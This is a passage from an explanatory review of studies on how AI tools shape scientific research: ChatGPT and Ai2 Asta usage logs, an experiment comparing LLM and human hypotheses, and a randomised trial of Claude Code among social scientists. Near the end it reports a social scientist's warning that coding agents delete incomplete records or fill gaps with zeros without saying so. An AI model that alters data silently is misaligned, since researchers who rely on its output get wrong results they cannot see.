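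OpenAI could measure the risk in its logs without anyone reading a message. A classifier could label the topic of each idea that ChatGPT proposed and each idea that a scientist supplied. If the ten most common topics in a field accounted for 40% of ChatGPT's proposals but only 20% of the scientists' own ideas, ChatGPT would be steering that field towards fewer topics, at least to the extent that scientists followed its advice.

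AI could also narrow research through peer review. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which worried Bik because many journals restrict or forbid its use in peer review. Some of these manuscripts may have been the scientists' own drafts. But if many reviewers rely on the same model, and it underrates unusual work, such work will be harder to publish and scientists will have less reason to attempt it.

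Liao leaves open the question of how many AI-generated ideas reach finished papers. OpenAI could start to answer it by asking members of the plan for permission to match their ideation messages with the papers they publish over the next few years. A match would show that an idea reached a published paper, but not that the scientist needed ChatGPT to think of it.

The plan's expansion may offer a better test. OpenAI said applications would open on 23 November and the next 50,000 grants would go to eligible applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. If more people apply than there are places, those who applied just before the places ran out should be very similar to those who applied just after. Researchers could compare the topics of the two groups' later papers and attribute a difference to the free access, much as in a randomised trial. The difference would probably be small, since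 anyone who missed out can pay for ChatGPT or use a competing model, and the papers would take years to appear.

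## Search and question logs from Ai2's Asta

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI keep the messages behind their studies private, but in February 2026 Ai2 released 258,935 queries to its research assistant Asta and 432,059 records of what users clicked or opened. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) describe and analyse the data in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*. They all work at Ai2, which built Asta and offers it for free.

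The queries date from February to August 2025 and come only from users who agreed to share them. Users entered them in PaperFinder, which searches for papers, or ScholarQA, which answers a question with a written report. Ai2 later combined the two tools. Most of the queries predate the name Asta, which Ai2's *Asta* (2025) introduced on 26 August.

People mostly used both tools to find and understand existing research. A small share asked about gaps in the literature. Of the requests in the logs, these are the most closely related to choosing a research problem.

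### How the tools find papers

Both tools search for papers before they answer. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an LLM first rewrites the user's question as two searches. One matches keywords in more than 100 million abstracts, and the other finds passages with a similar meaning in 11.7 million full-text papers. Together they return up to 20 abstracts and 256 passages. A second model scores these against the question and keeps the best 50. The LLM then picks out relevant quotes, groups them by theme, and writes the report one section at a time, with citations. If it has no quotes for a section, it writes from what it learned in training and labels the text "LLM Memory".

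According to Ai2 (2025), PaperFinder phrases the query in several ways, searches, and uses an LLM to judge how well each paper fits. It then follows citations to and from the best papers and searches again. By default, it runs a faster version that skips the repeat rounds.

These designs affect which research users see. PaperFinder gives some priority to recent and highly cited papers, and ScholarQA can search the full text of open-access papers only. But Asta's reports aren't limited to highly cited work. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) tested the report tool with ten questions about the study of science. Of the 262 references in the first round of reports, 21% were to papers with more than 100 citations, and 11% were to papers with none.

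### What people ask for

Haddad and colleagues had an LLM, GPT-4.1, label 30,000 randomly chosen queries by intent. A query could have several labels, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. Some examples are shortened.

| Intent | ScholarQA | PaperFinder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a broad topic | 51.6% | 65.0% | "GLP-1 and diabetes" |
| Explain a concept | 28.2% | 23.5% | "What are reasoning LLMs?" |
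| Understand a cause or relationship | 19.1% | 12.0% | "Does sleep consistency benefit overall health" |
| Find a specific fact | 12.6% | 2.8% | "What are the four core concepts of Rotter's theory?" |
| Get guidance on methods | 9.1% | 8.9% | "How often should I collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance?" |
| Compare things | 7.3% | 3.8% | "employer brand vs employer branding" |
| Draft an academic document | 6.2% | No such label | "write a comprehensive theoretical framework for attention" |
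| Find evidence for a claim | 5.7% | 7.7% | A source for a claim about hydrogen bonds |
| Review literature within set limits | 5.6% | 4.5% | "SIR Model Study (papers from 2020 to 2024)" |
| Find research gaps or limitations | 5.2% | 2.3% | "Survey on the limitations of classical NLP Evaluation Metrics" |
| Find practical applications | 4.2% | 5.0% | "how can a new leader on a unit reduce staff burnout" |
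| Find datasets or tools | 2.3% | 2.9% | "What is the best questionnaire to measure mathematics anxiety?" |
| Connect findings across papers | 2.1% | 2.5% | "topological structure of knowledge networks" |
| Get ideas or solutions | 1.7% | 1.1% | "Give me a cost-efficient way to build Rapid Antigen Tests" |
| Interpret data | 1.1% | 0.6% | "analyze UV-Visible peak of HDPE at 281 nm" |
| Expand or rewrite a text | 1.1% | 0.6% | "Improve this Materials and Methods section" |
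| Find a known paper | 0.7% | 4.1% | "Anderson and Moore's paper on the stability of the Kalman filter" |

In 6% to 7% of ScholarQA queries, users asked for a draft or a rewrite, even though Ai2 built the tool to summarise literature. Not all of these users were working scientists. Ai2 gives the example of a user who wanted a PhD proposal that would get past the plagiarism checker Turnitin.

Labelling errors matter most for the smallest categories. Haddad and colleagues give one randomly chosen query for each label. The ScholarQA example for ideas and solutions is a request for existing research on using LLMs to generate scientific ideas, which looks like a literature search rather than a request for ideas.

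ScholarQA queries average 37 words and PaperFinder queries 17, compared with about 5 on Semantic Scholar, Ai2's ordinary academic search engine. They also contain more conditions, such as a date range or a type of study. ScholarQA queries average 0.82 conditions, compared with 0.15 on Semantic Scholar.

A few very long queries pull up the averages. If nine people type ten words each and a tenth pastes in a 280-word paragraph, the average is 37 words, even though most of the queries are much shorter. Short strings of keywords are still the most common kind of query on both AI tools, but they make up a smaller share than on Semantic Scholar, where they account for 98% of queries.

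People also describe what they want in less technical language, which is more relevant to research direction. About 66% of PaperFinder queries contain an abstract concept, compared with 38% on Semantic Scholar. To illustrate, Haddad and colleagues contrast "BERT fine-tuning instability" with a question about why some language models behave unpredictably after further training. A biologist could ask the second without knowing machine learning jargon. This could make it easier to enter a new field, although the logs don't show how many users were searching outside their own.

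### What people open and click

ScholarQA shows each section of a report as a title and a one-sentence summary, and users click to read the rest. They skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened the second section most often. They opened sections out of order in 52% of reports.

Clicking a citation shows the excerpt behind the claim. Users did this 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first, so some seem to learn to check the evidence. The increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 in 100 reports to about 13.

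In a sample of about 10,000 ScholarQA reports, roughly 5% led to a click on a link to a cited paper, compared with at least 15% for PaperFinder. Some users may have read the excerpt and found the paper another way. But if most people read only the report, the papers it cites and the points it emphasizes will strongly influence what they think a field has and hasn't studied.

About half of ScholarQA users (50.5%) and 42.1% of PaperFinder users reopened an earlier report, typically four to six hours later. Fewer (18.8% and 14.8%, respectively) resubmitted nearly the same query, usually within 16 minutes and often with a small change such as a different language.

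### Experience and field

Users' queries became more specific as they gained experience. Broad exploration fell from 61% of first queries to 53% of queries after the tenth, while requests for evidence to support a claim rose from 6% to 10%.

Some of this change may be a selection effect. Only 10% of people whose first query produced an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first query succeeded, so later queries come disproportionately from people whose needs suited the tools. Haddad and colleagues say they tracked the same users over time, but give conflicting figures for how many stayed. In one passage, about 40% of users made at least two queries and fewer than 10% made ten or more, while in another, two-thirds made more than one query and over half of that group made more than 15. If the first set of figures is right, the "experienced" users are a small and unusually committed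 group.

Computer science queries were the most likely to ask for ideas, and history queries the least likely. This difference may be due to the tools as much as the fields. According to Ai2's *Getting Started Guide*, the report tool's index covers computer science, medicine, environmental science and biology. A historian who got a thin report on medieval trade would have little reason to return and ask for a research idea.

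### What open logs make possible

Anyone can read the queries in the released data and relabel them if they disagree with GPT-4.1's labels. This isn't possible with *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to a scientific AI agent. *K-Bench* promises scores that will let readers reproduce its analyses, but it withholds the requests because they are user content, so readers can't judge whether the scores are fair.

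The Asta files also connect each query to the papers that the tool showed or cited and the links that the user clicked. An outsider could use them to measure how often the same few papers turn up across all queries on a topic, which would test one way AI might narrow science. Ai2 separately publishes counts of how often its reports cite each paper. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa analysed these counts and found that 55% of about 2.1 million cited papers dated from 2020 or later. To tell whether the tool favours recent work, they would need to compare this 55% with the share of recent papers in the index.

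The release doesn't include the text of the reports, so nobody outside Ai2 can see which research gaps ScholarQA proposed, although the section titles may give hints. None of the six files records clicks on evidence. Ai2 also removed all user identifiers, so outsiders can't check the findings about experience or about users returning to old reports, or tell a professor from an undergraduate.

Ai2 had good reason to remove them. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attempt to identify scientists from 125 interview transcripts released by Anthropic. An LLM agent found the specific publication discussed in six of the 24 transcripts that mentioned one. A scientist's queries over six months could reveal even more, especially if they described an unpublished project.

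### Research gaps and the choice of problem

If the shares in the table hold for the whole dataset, it contains about 6,000 to 13,500 requests about gaps and limitations, depending on how many queries went to each tool. These requests give AI many chances to influence what people study, though some allow more influence than others.

One user asked for reviews of software that evaluates students' English writing, then added "What is the gap?" This user may not have chosen a question yet and could take one from the answer. Another, who seems to have an idea already and to be checking whether it is new, asked whether anyone had studied the effect of noisy rewards on a method of training LLMs outside mathematics. A third kind of user has chosen a study and needs a gap to justify it in the introduction. Haddad and colleagues count all three under the same label.

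The label also misses some relevant requests. The taxonomy lists "What are the best research questions related to the following research Gap?" as a request for guidance on methods, even though the answer could determine what the user studies next.

Even the full text of a query may not reveal the user's goal. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had 19 computer scientists pick queries that users had submitted to ScholarQA, then choose from a list of possible additions to each report. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of the same queries, and their choices often changed. One had at first wanted a new way to interpret hallucinations, but rejected it the second time because they were looking for solutions.

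The participants were also less likely to choose additions that proposed research ideas than changes to a report's content or style. They accepted 80% of offers to summarise key points but only 49% of offers to connect the topic to other fields. Some of the rejected connections were bad because the LLM had forced a link between the topic and the participant's own papers. But the result is still a reason to doubt that researchers will explore other disciplines just because a tool suggests it.

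ScholarQA may also report a gap in the literature only because it didn't retrieve the relevant papers. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa repeated their ten questions four days later and often got different references. For one question, only 13 of the 38 papers cited the first time were cited again, while for another, 21 of 22 were. A scientist who trusts a single report could therefore work on a question that someone has already answered. But this instability could slightly reduce crowding, since scientists who ask the same question may see different papers and notice different gaps.

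Asta has since added a feature that is more relevant to problem choice. Ai2's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a user can enter a research question and get candidate theories with testable predictions, based on up to 100 papers. Expert reviewers judged most of the output to be good synthesis of existing knowledge rather than discovery. Logs of this feature would show which hypotheses the tool offered. Ai2 may be able to match these logs with later papers more easily than OpenAI could, because many authors already have profiles on Semantic Scholar.

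## An experiment on hypotheses written by people and by AI

OpenAI's and Ai2's logs show that scientists ask AI tools about research ideas and gaps, but neither organisation has published the ideas the tools suggested. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected such ideas in an experiment. They gave 26 LLMs puzzles from real papers, compared the LLMs' hypotheses with those of the papers' authors, and asked these authors to rate the LLMs' hypotheses. Most of the team works at the University of Chicago. James Evans, who supervised the study, is also affiliated with Google.

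### How the team produced the hypotheses

The team collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. From each paper, an LLM extracted the puzzle the authors tried to solve, their hypotheses and some background facts.

One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten the lives of fruit flies. The authors hypothesized that the bacteria shorten life on protein-rich diets and extend it on protein-poor ones. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed that the bacteria shorten life by damaging the gut lining as the flies age.

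The LLMs saw only the background and the puzzle. The team discarded puzzles that too closely resembled the authors' hypotheses, and two people then checked 300 of the remaining puzzles for hints about the direction of the answer. One found no hints in 92% of them, and the other found none in 82%.

Seven of the LLMs were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, and the other 19, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were not. None was a Claude model, and all are now more than a year old. Each LLM proposed as many hypotheses as the paper's authors had.

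The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (about 6%) took part. After removing incomplete and careless responses, the team had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Each scientist saw up to five AI hypotheses about their own paper's puzzle and rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility of testing, and probability of being true. They also rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to study it for a new paper.

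The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they didn't rate any written by other people. So their ratings show which AI ideas they prefer, but not whether they would prefer a colleague's ideas to the AI's. The comparison between people and AI comes from analysing the text of the hypotheses.

### Why so few null hypotheses?

A null hypothesis predicts that an effect is absent. Most statistical tests involve one, but Bao and colleagues counted only those that the researcher expected to be true. For example, in one paper, social scientists predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change how they felt about the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would make them feel warmer towards it.

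Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly all the LLMs did so in fewer than 0.4%. In a further test on 10,000 papers, the authors proposed nulls in 103, Llama 3.1 8B in 33, GPT-4.1 in six and o3 in two. The models still proposed fewer nulls than the authors when given a paper's introduction. In 90.6% of cases where the authors had proposed a null, none of the models did.

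Bao and colleagues suggest that LLMs learn this habit from published papers, which rarely report finding no effect. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for "publishable" hypotheses and journals often prefer positive results. The scientists also had an advantage over the LLMs because they knew their results when they wrote their papers. A scientist whose experiment finds no effect can write the paper as though they had expected none.

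Even if LLMs wrote every hypothesis, fewer than 1% of papers would lose a null result. But losing even a few could matter, because one convincing demonstration that a treatment doesn't work can save dozens of laboratories from trying it.

### How the team measured diversity

To compare the range of ideas, the team used a model that turns each text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. By this measure, hypotheses about the same paper from different non-reasoning models were more alike than those from any other group.

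The team also measured how far each hypothesis lay from its puzzle and in which direction. Suppose the map is a single line, with one puzzle at 2 and another at 7. Model A's hypotheses are at 3 and 8, so its moves are both +1, with a standard deviation of zero. Model B's are at 3 and 4, so its moves are +1 and −3, with a standard deviation of 2. Model B counts as more diverse because its moves differ between the two puzzles.

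On the real map, reduced to two or three dimensions, reasoning models had a larger spread than the other models (0.15 against 0.09 by one method), and their spread didn't differ significantly from that of human authors. This is encouraging, but with only seven reasoning models, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

It also doesn't rule out crowding, because a model can respond differently to different puzzles and still give everyone who asks about the same puzzle the same answer. The team collected only one response per model for each paper, so it couldn't test how much a model's answers vary between users.

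### How good suggestions can narrow a field

Identical suggestions can hurt a field even when they are the best ones available. Suppose five laboratories are looking for the cause of a disease, and exactly one of five possible causes is correct. The causes have probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%. A laboratory that tests the correct cause has a 50% chance of confirming it.

If each laboratory tests a different cause, one of them will test the correct cause, so the field has a 50% chance of success. Now suppose all five ask an LLM, which correctly recommends the most probable cause, and all test that cause. The field succeeds only if that cause is correct and at least one laboratory confirms it, which has a probability of 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 29%.

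Each laboratory still has a good reason to follow the advice, because its own chance of confirming the cause is 15% (0.3 × 0.5), compared with an average of 10% when the laboratories test different causes. But if they all follow it, four of the five possible causes go untested.

### LLMs' preferences among topics and methods

Other studies from 2026 suggest that LLMs propose certain kinds of ideas more often than others. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 papers in machine learning and natural science. They gave nine LLMs the titles and abstracts of those works, asked each LLM for a new idea, and compared it with the idea in the real paper.

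Between 47% and 64% of the LLMs' ideas were motivated by a need to link separate areas of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the LLMs' ideas and 5% of the human ones. People more often replaced one faulty part of an existing method or separated two mechanisms that others had confused.

The prompt asked the models to find gaps across several papers, which may have encouraged them to connect those papers. But the preference remained when Chen and colleagues tried other wordings. The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, while the LLMs' ideas were first attempts.

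Reasoning made the ideas less varied in this study. When the team switched on a "thinking" mode in two models, the share of ideas about linking separate areas rose from 50% to 71% in one and from 52% to 59% in the other. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models produced more diverse ideas, but they compared separate models, which may differ in other ways. The two studies also measured different kinds of variety. A model that proposes combining genetics with ecology, then chemistry with robotics, covers different subjects but repeats the same type of idea.

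LLMs also seem to favour a small set of methods. In *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs the research questions from 1,000 computer science papers and asked how to study them. Among other things, they compared the AI models the LLMs suggested using with those the papers had used. The variety in the papers' choices was equivalent to 1,232 equally popular models, while the variety in the LLMs' suggestions was equivalent to only 59 to 96.

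Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because computer scientists often test models they have just built, which an LLM couldn't know about. Carlon and colleagues also gave the LLMs only the research question, so a scientist who supplied more detail might get more varied advice.

If many scientists use the same methods, they may also make the same mistakes. Bao and colleagues account for this with a formula in their simulation of science. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of r, then n studies reduce random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, a value the team chose for illustration, ten studies reduce error as much as about 3.6 independent ones, and a million reduce it as much as about five.

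Using several LLMs may not solve the problem, because different models often have similar preferences. Carlon and colleagues found that the LLMs' choices generally resembled each other more than they resembled the papers'. Chen and colleagues found the same for two models' research ideas. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked LLMs to choose between two future directions for a project. These models also shared some preferences that differed from the authors'.

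The preferences aren't identical, however. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, examined the scores that two LLMs gave to 73,489 health and life science articles. One tended to give high scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and low scores to work involving surveys, patients or students, which could reflect real differences in quality. The other gave relatively higher scores to work on machine learning, so at least one of the models must have been biased.

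*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared ideas from LLM agents with the research that scientists went on to publish. The agents often picked similar directions but seldom the same concrete approaches, and their more unusual proposals tended to be weak. LLMs may therefore differ from scientists more in how they would study a topic than in which topic they would choose. If so, AI could narrow the methods scientists use without changing their topics much.

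### Which AI hypotheses scientists would pursue

A wide range of suggestions helps only if scientists are willing to pursue more than a few of them. In Bao and colleagues' survey, when a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability of being true, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average, on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. By these estimates, a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis rated 7 for probability and 3 for novelty would be about 0.8 points higher than for one with those ratings reversed.

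The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as more probable but less novel, and were more willing to pursue them even after the team accounted for those ratings.

This fits the pull towards safer projects in Google's survey, and it could make science narrower even if reasoning models produce a wide range of ideas. But scientists may be just as cautious about their colleagues' ideas, in which case the effect isn't specific to AI.

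Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they didn't rate them as significantly worse. Across all fields, the gap in willingness between the least and most cited scientists was only about 0.16 points. The difference was mostly in social science, where the team's estimates imply a gap of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine.

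Saying you would pursue an idea is also much easier than spending two years on it. The team told participants they were free to use the hypotheses, so a follow-up could check whether participants' later papers match the hypotheses they saw more often than similar ones that the LLMs generated but the team never showed them. If they do, the suggestions probably influenced what those scientists studied.

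Having an AI choose among the hypotheses wouldn't necessarily help. The LLMs that the team tested as judges gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly good score, and their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than those written by people, by 7.3 to 6.2 for one judge and 6.7 to 4.4 for another. A laboratory that used such a judge to rank its backlog could favour AI's ideas over its own for no good reason.

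### The analysis of 39 million papers

Bao and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in the 38.9 million medicine and social science papers published from 2010 to 2025. They measured the share of papers whose abstracts contained no null statement, which is a sentence that reports or predicts the absence of an effect. This share had been falling, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a larger rise in medicine.

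They also placed the papers on a map and treated each field as a circle, centred on the average position of its papers in a given year. The radius is the papers' average distance from that centre. After 2022, the centres of both fields moved away from their 2010 positions faster. In medicine, the radius grew briefly and then shrank, which suggests that papers became more similar.

We might expect these changes if AI were narrowing science, but ChatGPT may not have caused them. Many medical papers published in 2023 came from studies that began before ChatGPT's release, so it can't have suggested their hypotheses. The pandemic is another possible cause, since many medical researchers began studying COVID-19 in 2020 and later returned to other subjects. That could have moved the centre of medicine and changed its radius even if nobody had used an LLM.

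LLMs might also have changed the abstracts without changing the research. The team tested this by asking Claude to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements stayed the same. But the test didn't cover abstracts that an LLM writes from the full paper, which may leave out null results.

The main difficulty is that the team didn't know which authors had used LLMs. If it had known, it could have compared their papers with similar papers by other authors. If the share without null statements had risen by three percentage points among users and two among non-users, for example, LLMs might explain about one point of the users' increase, and something else would explain the other two.

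## A randomised trial of coding agents in social science

A randomised trial avoids the main difficulty in Bao and colleagues' analysis of papers, because the team running it decides who gets the tool. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran one with social scientists in the United States and Canada, and Anthropic published the results on 7 December 2026. Over six months, researchers with free access to Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but the team found no clear increase in papers.

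### How quickly coding agents spread

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes the survey that participants answered first. Of the 1,260 quantitative social scientists who responded in February and March 2026, 81% had used AI chatbots in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The survey counted only agents that run in the command line, a text window for typing instructions to a computer, so it missed people who used agents only through desktop apps.

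Use of coding agents ranged from 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists to 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, compared with less than half that share of tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as those with typically female names, and a gap remained within the same field and career stage.

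Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, found much lower use in scientists' public code. Some researchers link their ORCID, an identifier that distinguishes authors with similar names, to their account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. When Claude Code saves a change there, known as a commit, it lists itself as a co-author by default. Of 15,933 scientists with active accounts and recent publications, 331 (2.1%) had made such commits by February 2026. Rates were highest in economics and the social sciences, at up to 3.4%, and lowest in mathematics and environmental science, at about 1.4%.

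Even 3.4% is less than a tenth of the rate among economists in Anthropic's survey. Yang's method misses people who keep their code private, turn off the co-author label or use another company's agent. Anthropic's survey overstates use because it recruited people by offering them a chance of free access to Claude. The true rate among economists in early 2026 was probably between the two.

The two studies also disagree about seniority. Yang found higher use among early-career and senior scientists than among those three to ten years past their first publication, who may avoid risks while seeking tenure. But senior scientists with active GitHub accounts presumably still write code themselves, while many tenured professors leave it to their students. The 331 users also make small groups when divided by field or career stage. If 500 of Yang's scientists were economists, for example, a rate of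 3.4% would be 17 people.

Regular use among participants who weren't given access rose from 20% in March to 40% in early October, according to *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on the trial. This is a problem for the trial because many people in the control group started using the tool it was supposed to test.

### Who took part and what they received

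In their recruitment notice, Lyttelton and Wilmers invited researchers, from third-year doctoral students to full professors, who worked with quantitative data and had an empirical paper from the previous six months. 송 reports that the trial followed 1,208 people. The team did not randomise the 248 who already used coding agents, but surveyed them separately as "early adopters".

Of the other 960, the team randomly gave 400 a tutorial and two free months (worth about $200) of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code. The remaining 560 were the control group and, according to the recruitment notice, would receive gift cards for completing the later surveys. The trial therefore tested access and a tutorial together. The tutorial may have mattered, since only 16% of respondents to APPAM's survey had received AI training from their university or employer, according to PolicyViz.

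The team randomised whole departments rather than individuals. This makes it less likely that someone with free access will teach a colleague in the control group to use Claude Code. It also makes the results less precise, because people in the same department tend to resemble each other. The team registered its outcomes and statistical models in advance, so it couldn't choose those that gave the most impressive result.

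At six months, 82% of the researchers with access and 79% of the control group answered the survey. If the three extra respondents per hundred had each started twice as many projects as everyone else, they would have raised their group's average by about 3.7%. The difference in response rates therefore probably explains little of the 14% increase. Drop-out could still affect the result if different kinds of people left the two groups.

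Anthropic sells Claude Code, and two of the trial's three authors have worked there. Massenkoff is an employee, and Wilmers took a paid position during the study while on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The recruitment notice named the Gates Foundation and Anthropic as funders. According to 송, the final disclosure instead says that MIT's business school paid for the research and that Anthropic supplied only the accounts and the computing for the analysis. The outcomes were registered in advance, which limits how far these interests could have affected the results. The trial also found no clear increase in papers, a result Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted.

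### Results after six months

The researchers with access used AI more than the control group did for the technical work in the middle of a project. In the recent papers that participants shared, 34% of those with access had used AI to clean data, against 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions. The two groups were almost equally likely to use AI to come up with ideas or design the research.

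The table gives the main outcomes 송 reports, adjusted for differences between the groups. Both columns show differences from the control group, but only those in the first column are based on random assignment.

| Outcome | Randomly given access | Early adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers posted, submitted or resubmitted | +3.5% | +27% |
| Quality score | +0.02 standard deviations | +0.28 standard deviations |
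| Estimated effort behind the paper | +0.05 standard deviations | +0.24 standard deviations |

The trial found no clear effect of access on papers, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. Papers could still have risen by 14%, as much as project starts did, so the popular summary that researchers "started more but finished no more" overstates the evidence.

*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers on six aspects of quality. An increase of 0.02 standard deviations would move an average paper from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The model also estimated how much effort a capable team would have needed to produce each paper with pre-2023 tools. This estimate, which was meant to detect more ambitious work, barely changed either.

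LLM judges agreed only loosely with scientists in the experiment on hypotheses, so a human panel might have scored these papers differently. A Claude model might also give higher scores to papers that Claude helped write. But that bias would have raised the scores of papers by researchers with access, so it can't easily explain why those papers scored about the same as the control group's.

The increase in project starts is less certain than it looks, because participants reported their own starts and knew whether they had received free access. Someone given a $200 subscription might feel obliged to report a new project. The tool could also change what people count as a start. A sociologist who would once have had only an idea and a downloaded dataset might now also have three charts that Claude Code made in ten minutes, and so call the work a project. Papers are easier to count, since each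 one has been posted or sent to a journal.

The 14% increase represents roughly 0.3 extra projects per researcher, or 120 across the 400. *Anthropic 最新研究* (郑佳美, 2026) reports that access increased daily use of coding agents by about 0.9 hours on average, and that the team linked three more hours of daily use to about one more project over six months (0.9 / 3 = 0.3). If 0.3 projects is a 14% increase, researchers in the control group started about 2.1 each (0.3 / 0.14).

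At six months, 46% of participants with access used a coding agent regularly, compared with 27% of the control group. The 14% is therefore the effect of being offered Claude Code, and the effect of using it may be larger. After the free months ended, 31% of those with access paid for Claude Max themselves, compared with 14% of the control group. Claude Max costs about $100 a month, so this suggests that many found the tool valuable even though the team couldn't detect an increase in papers.

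### What the early adopters show about selection

Randomly assigned access to coding agents increased the number of papers by an estimated 3.5% and barely improved their quality. Early adopters produced 27% more papers than the control group, and their average quality score would put a typical paper at about the 61st percentile. Without the randomised group, these differences would have made agents look very effective. The most obvious explanation for the early adopters' higher scores and output is that productive researchers adopted agents sooner.

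The first survey supports this explanation. In the six months before the survey, agent users had posted about 75% more working papers than other researchers in the same field and career stage. But discussion of Claude Code only began to grow quickly in late December 2025, about two months before the survey, so many of those papers were probably well under way before the researchers used an agent. Agent users also hadn't submitted more new papers to journals, so their lead depended on which kind of output Anthropic counted.

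Selection may explain only part of the gap between 27% and 3.5%. All the early adopters were regular users when the trial began, while many people with free access never became regular users. The offer had raised regular use by 19 percentage points at the end, but the difference was presumably larger while access was free. Suppose it averaged 40 points over the six months. If the offer affected papers only through those additional users, the effect on each would be about 9% (3.5 / 0.4), with an interval from −16% to +36%, which includes 27%.

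The early adopters also used AI at more stages of research, including writing and revision, while the people given access mainly added it to coding and analysis. The paper suggests that the command line may have narrowed what new users tried, because it seems like a place to ask for code rather than for a missing dataset or a draft of the discussion section. If so, new users might gain more with a different interface or more practice, but the trial didn't test this.

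Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's second study of software developers had problems because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If the developers who gained most from AI were the most likely to refuse, those who remained would show a smaller benefit than developers overall.

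Lyttelton and colleagues avoided such refusals by letting the control group use any tools they liked, but this meant the control group could adopt agents too. They also didn't randomise the 248 people who had already chosen to use agents, who may have done so because agents suited their work especially well. The trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when a university gives agents to people who haven't yet adopted them, but weaker evidence of what existing users would lose without them.

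Participants who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial may have benefited more from access. In an exploratory analysis, access increased their papers by 23.6%. This makes sense, since a coding tool should help most where coding takes the most time. But the team hadn't registered this comparison in advance. And for the overall average to be 3.5%, access must have reduced everyone else's papers by about 17% if these participants made up half the sample, or by about 3% if they made up a quarter. Unless the group was small, chance probably inflated the 23.6%.

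### Why more starts might not lead to more papers

Six months is a short time in academic publishing. If a project typically takes 18 months from the first analysis to submission, every paper counted in the results would come from projects started before the trial. The results would then show only that agents did little to speed up projects already under way. Papers from the extra projects would appear between about September 2027 and the spring of 2028.

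Continuing the surveys would help, but less each year. The control group is adopting agents quickly, and most of the people given access didn't pay to keep Claude Max. By the time the extra projects could become papers, the two groups may be using much the same tools, so a small difference between them would be hard to interpret.

Bottlenecks elsewhere in the research process could also hold papers back. Among researchers who didn't use coding agents, 56% called obtaining data a moderate or major constraint and 49% said the same of writing, compared with 34% for cleaning data and coding. Of those given access, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write. 郑 reports that researchers with access didn't shift noticeable amounts of time from coding to reading and writing. They seem to have spent the time they saved on more coding, which would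 explain why they started more projects.

Researchers often have to obtain data early in a project. An economist can start a study of tax evasion in an afternoon, then wait a year for the government to release the tax records. An agent makes it easier to begin several such studies but doesn't shorten the wait. Unfinished studies would then accumulate, much like the backlog of untested hypotheses in Google's survey.

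Checking an agent's work may be a further bottleneck. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026), agents eliminated almost all the errors that stop code from running or returning a full set of results, but only about half of the silent errors, where the code runs and gives a wrong value. Harvard Physics' *Links*, a list of resources on AI agents, includes a diary in which a social scientist warns of agents deleting incomplete records or filling gaps with zeros without saying so. If richer people are more likely to skip a survey's income question, deleting their records makes the population look poorer, and the mistake isn't visible in the finished table.

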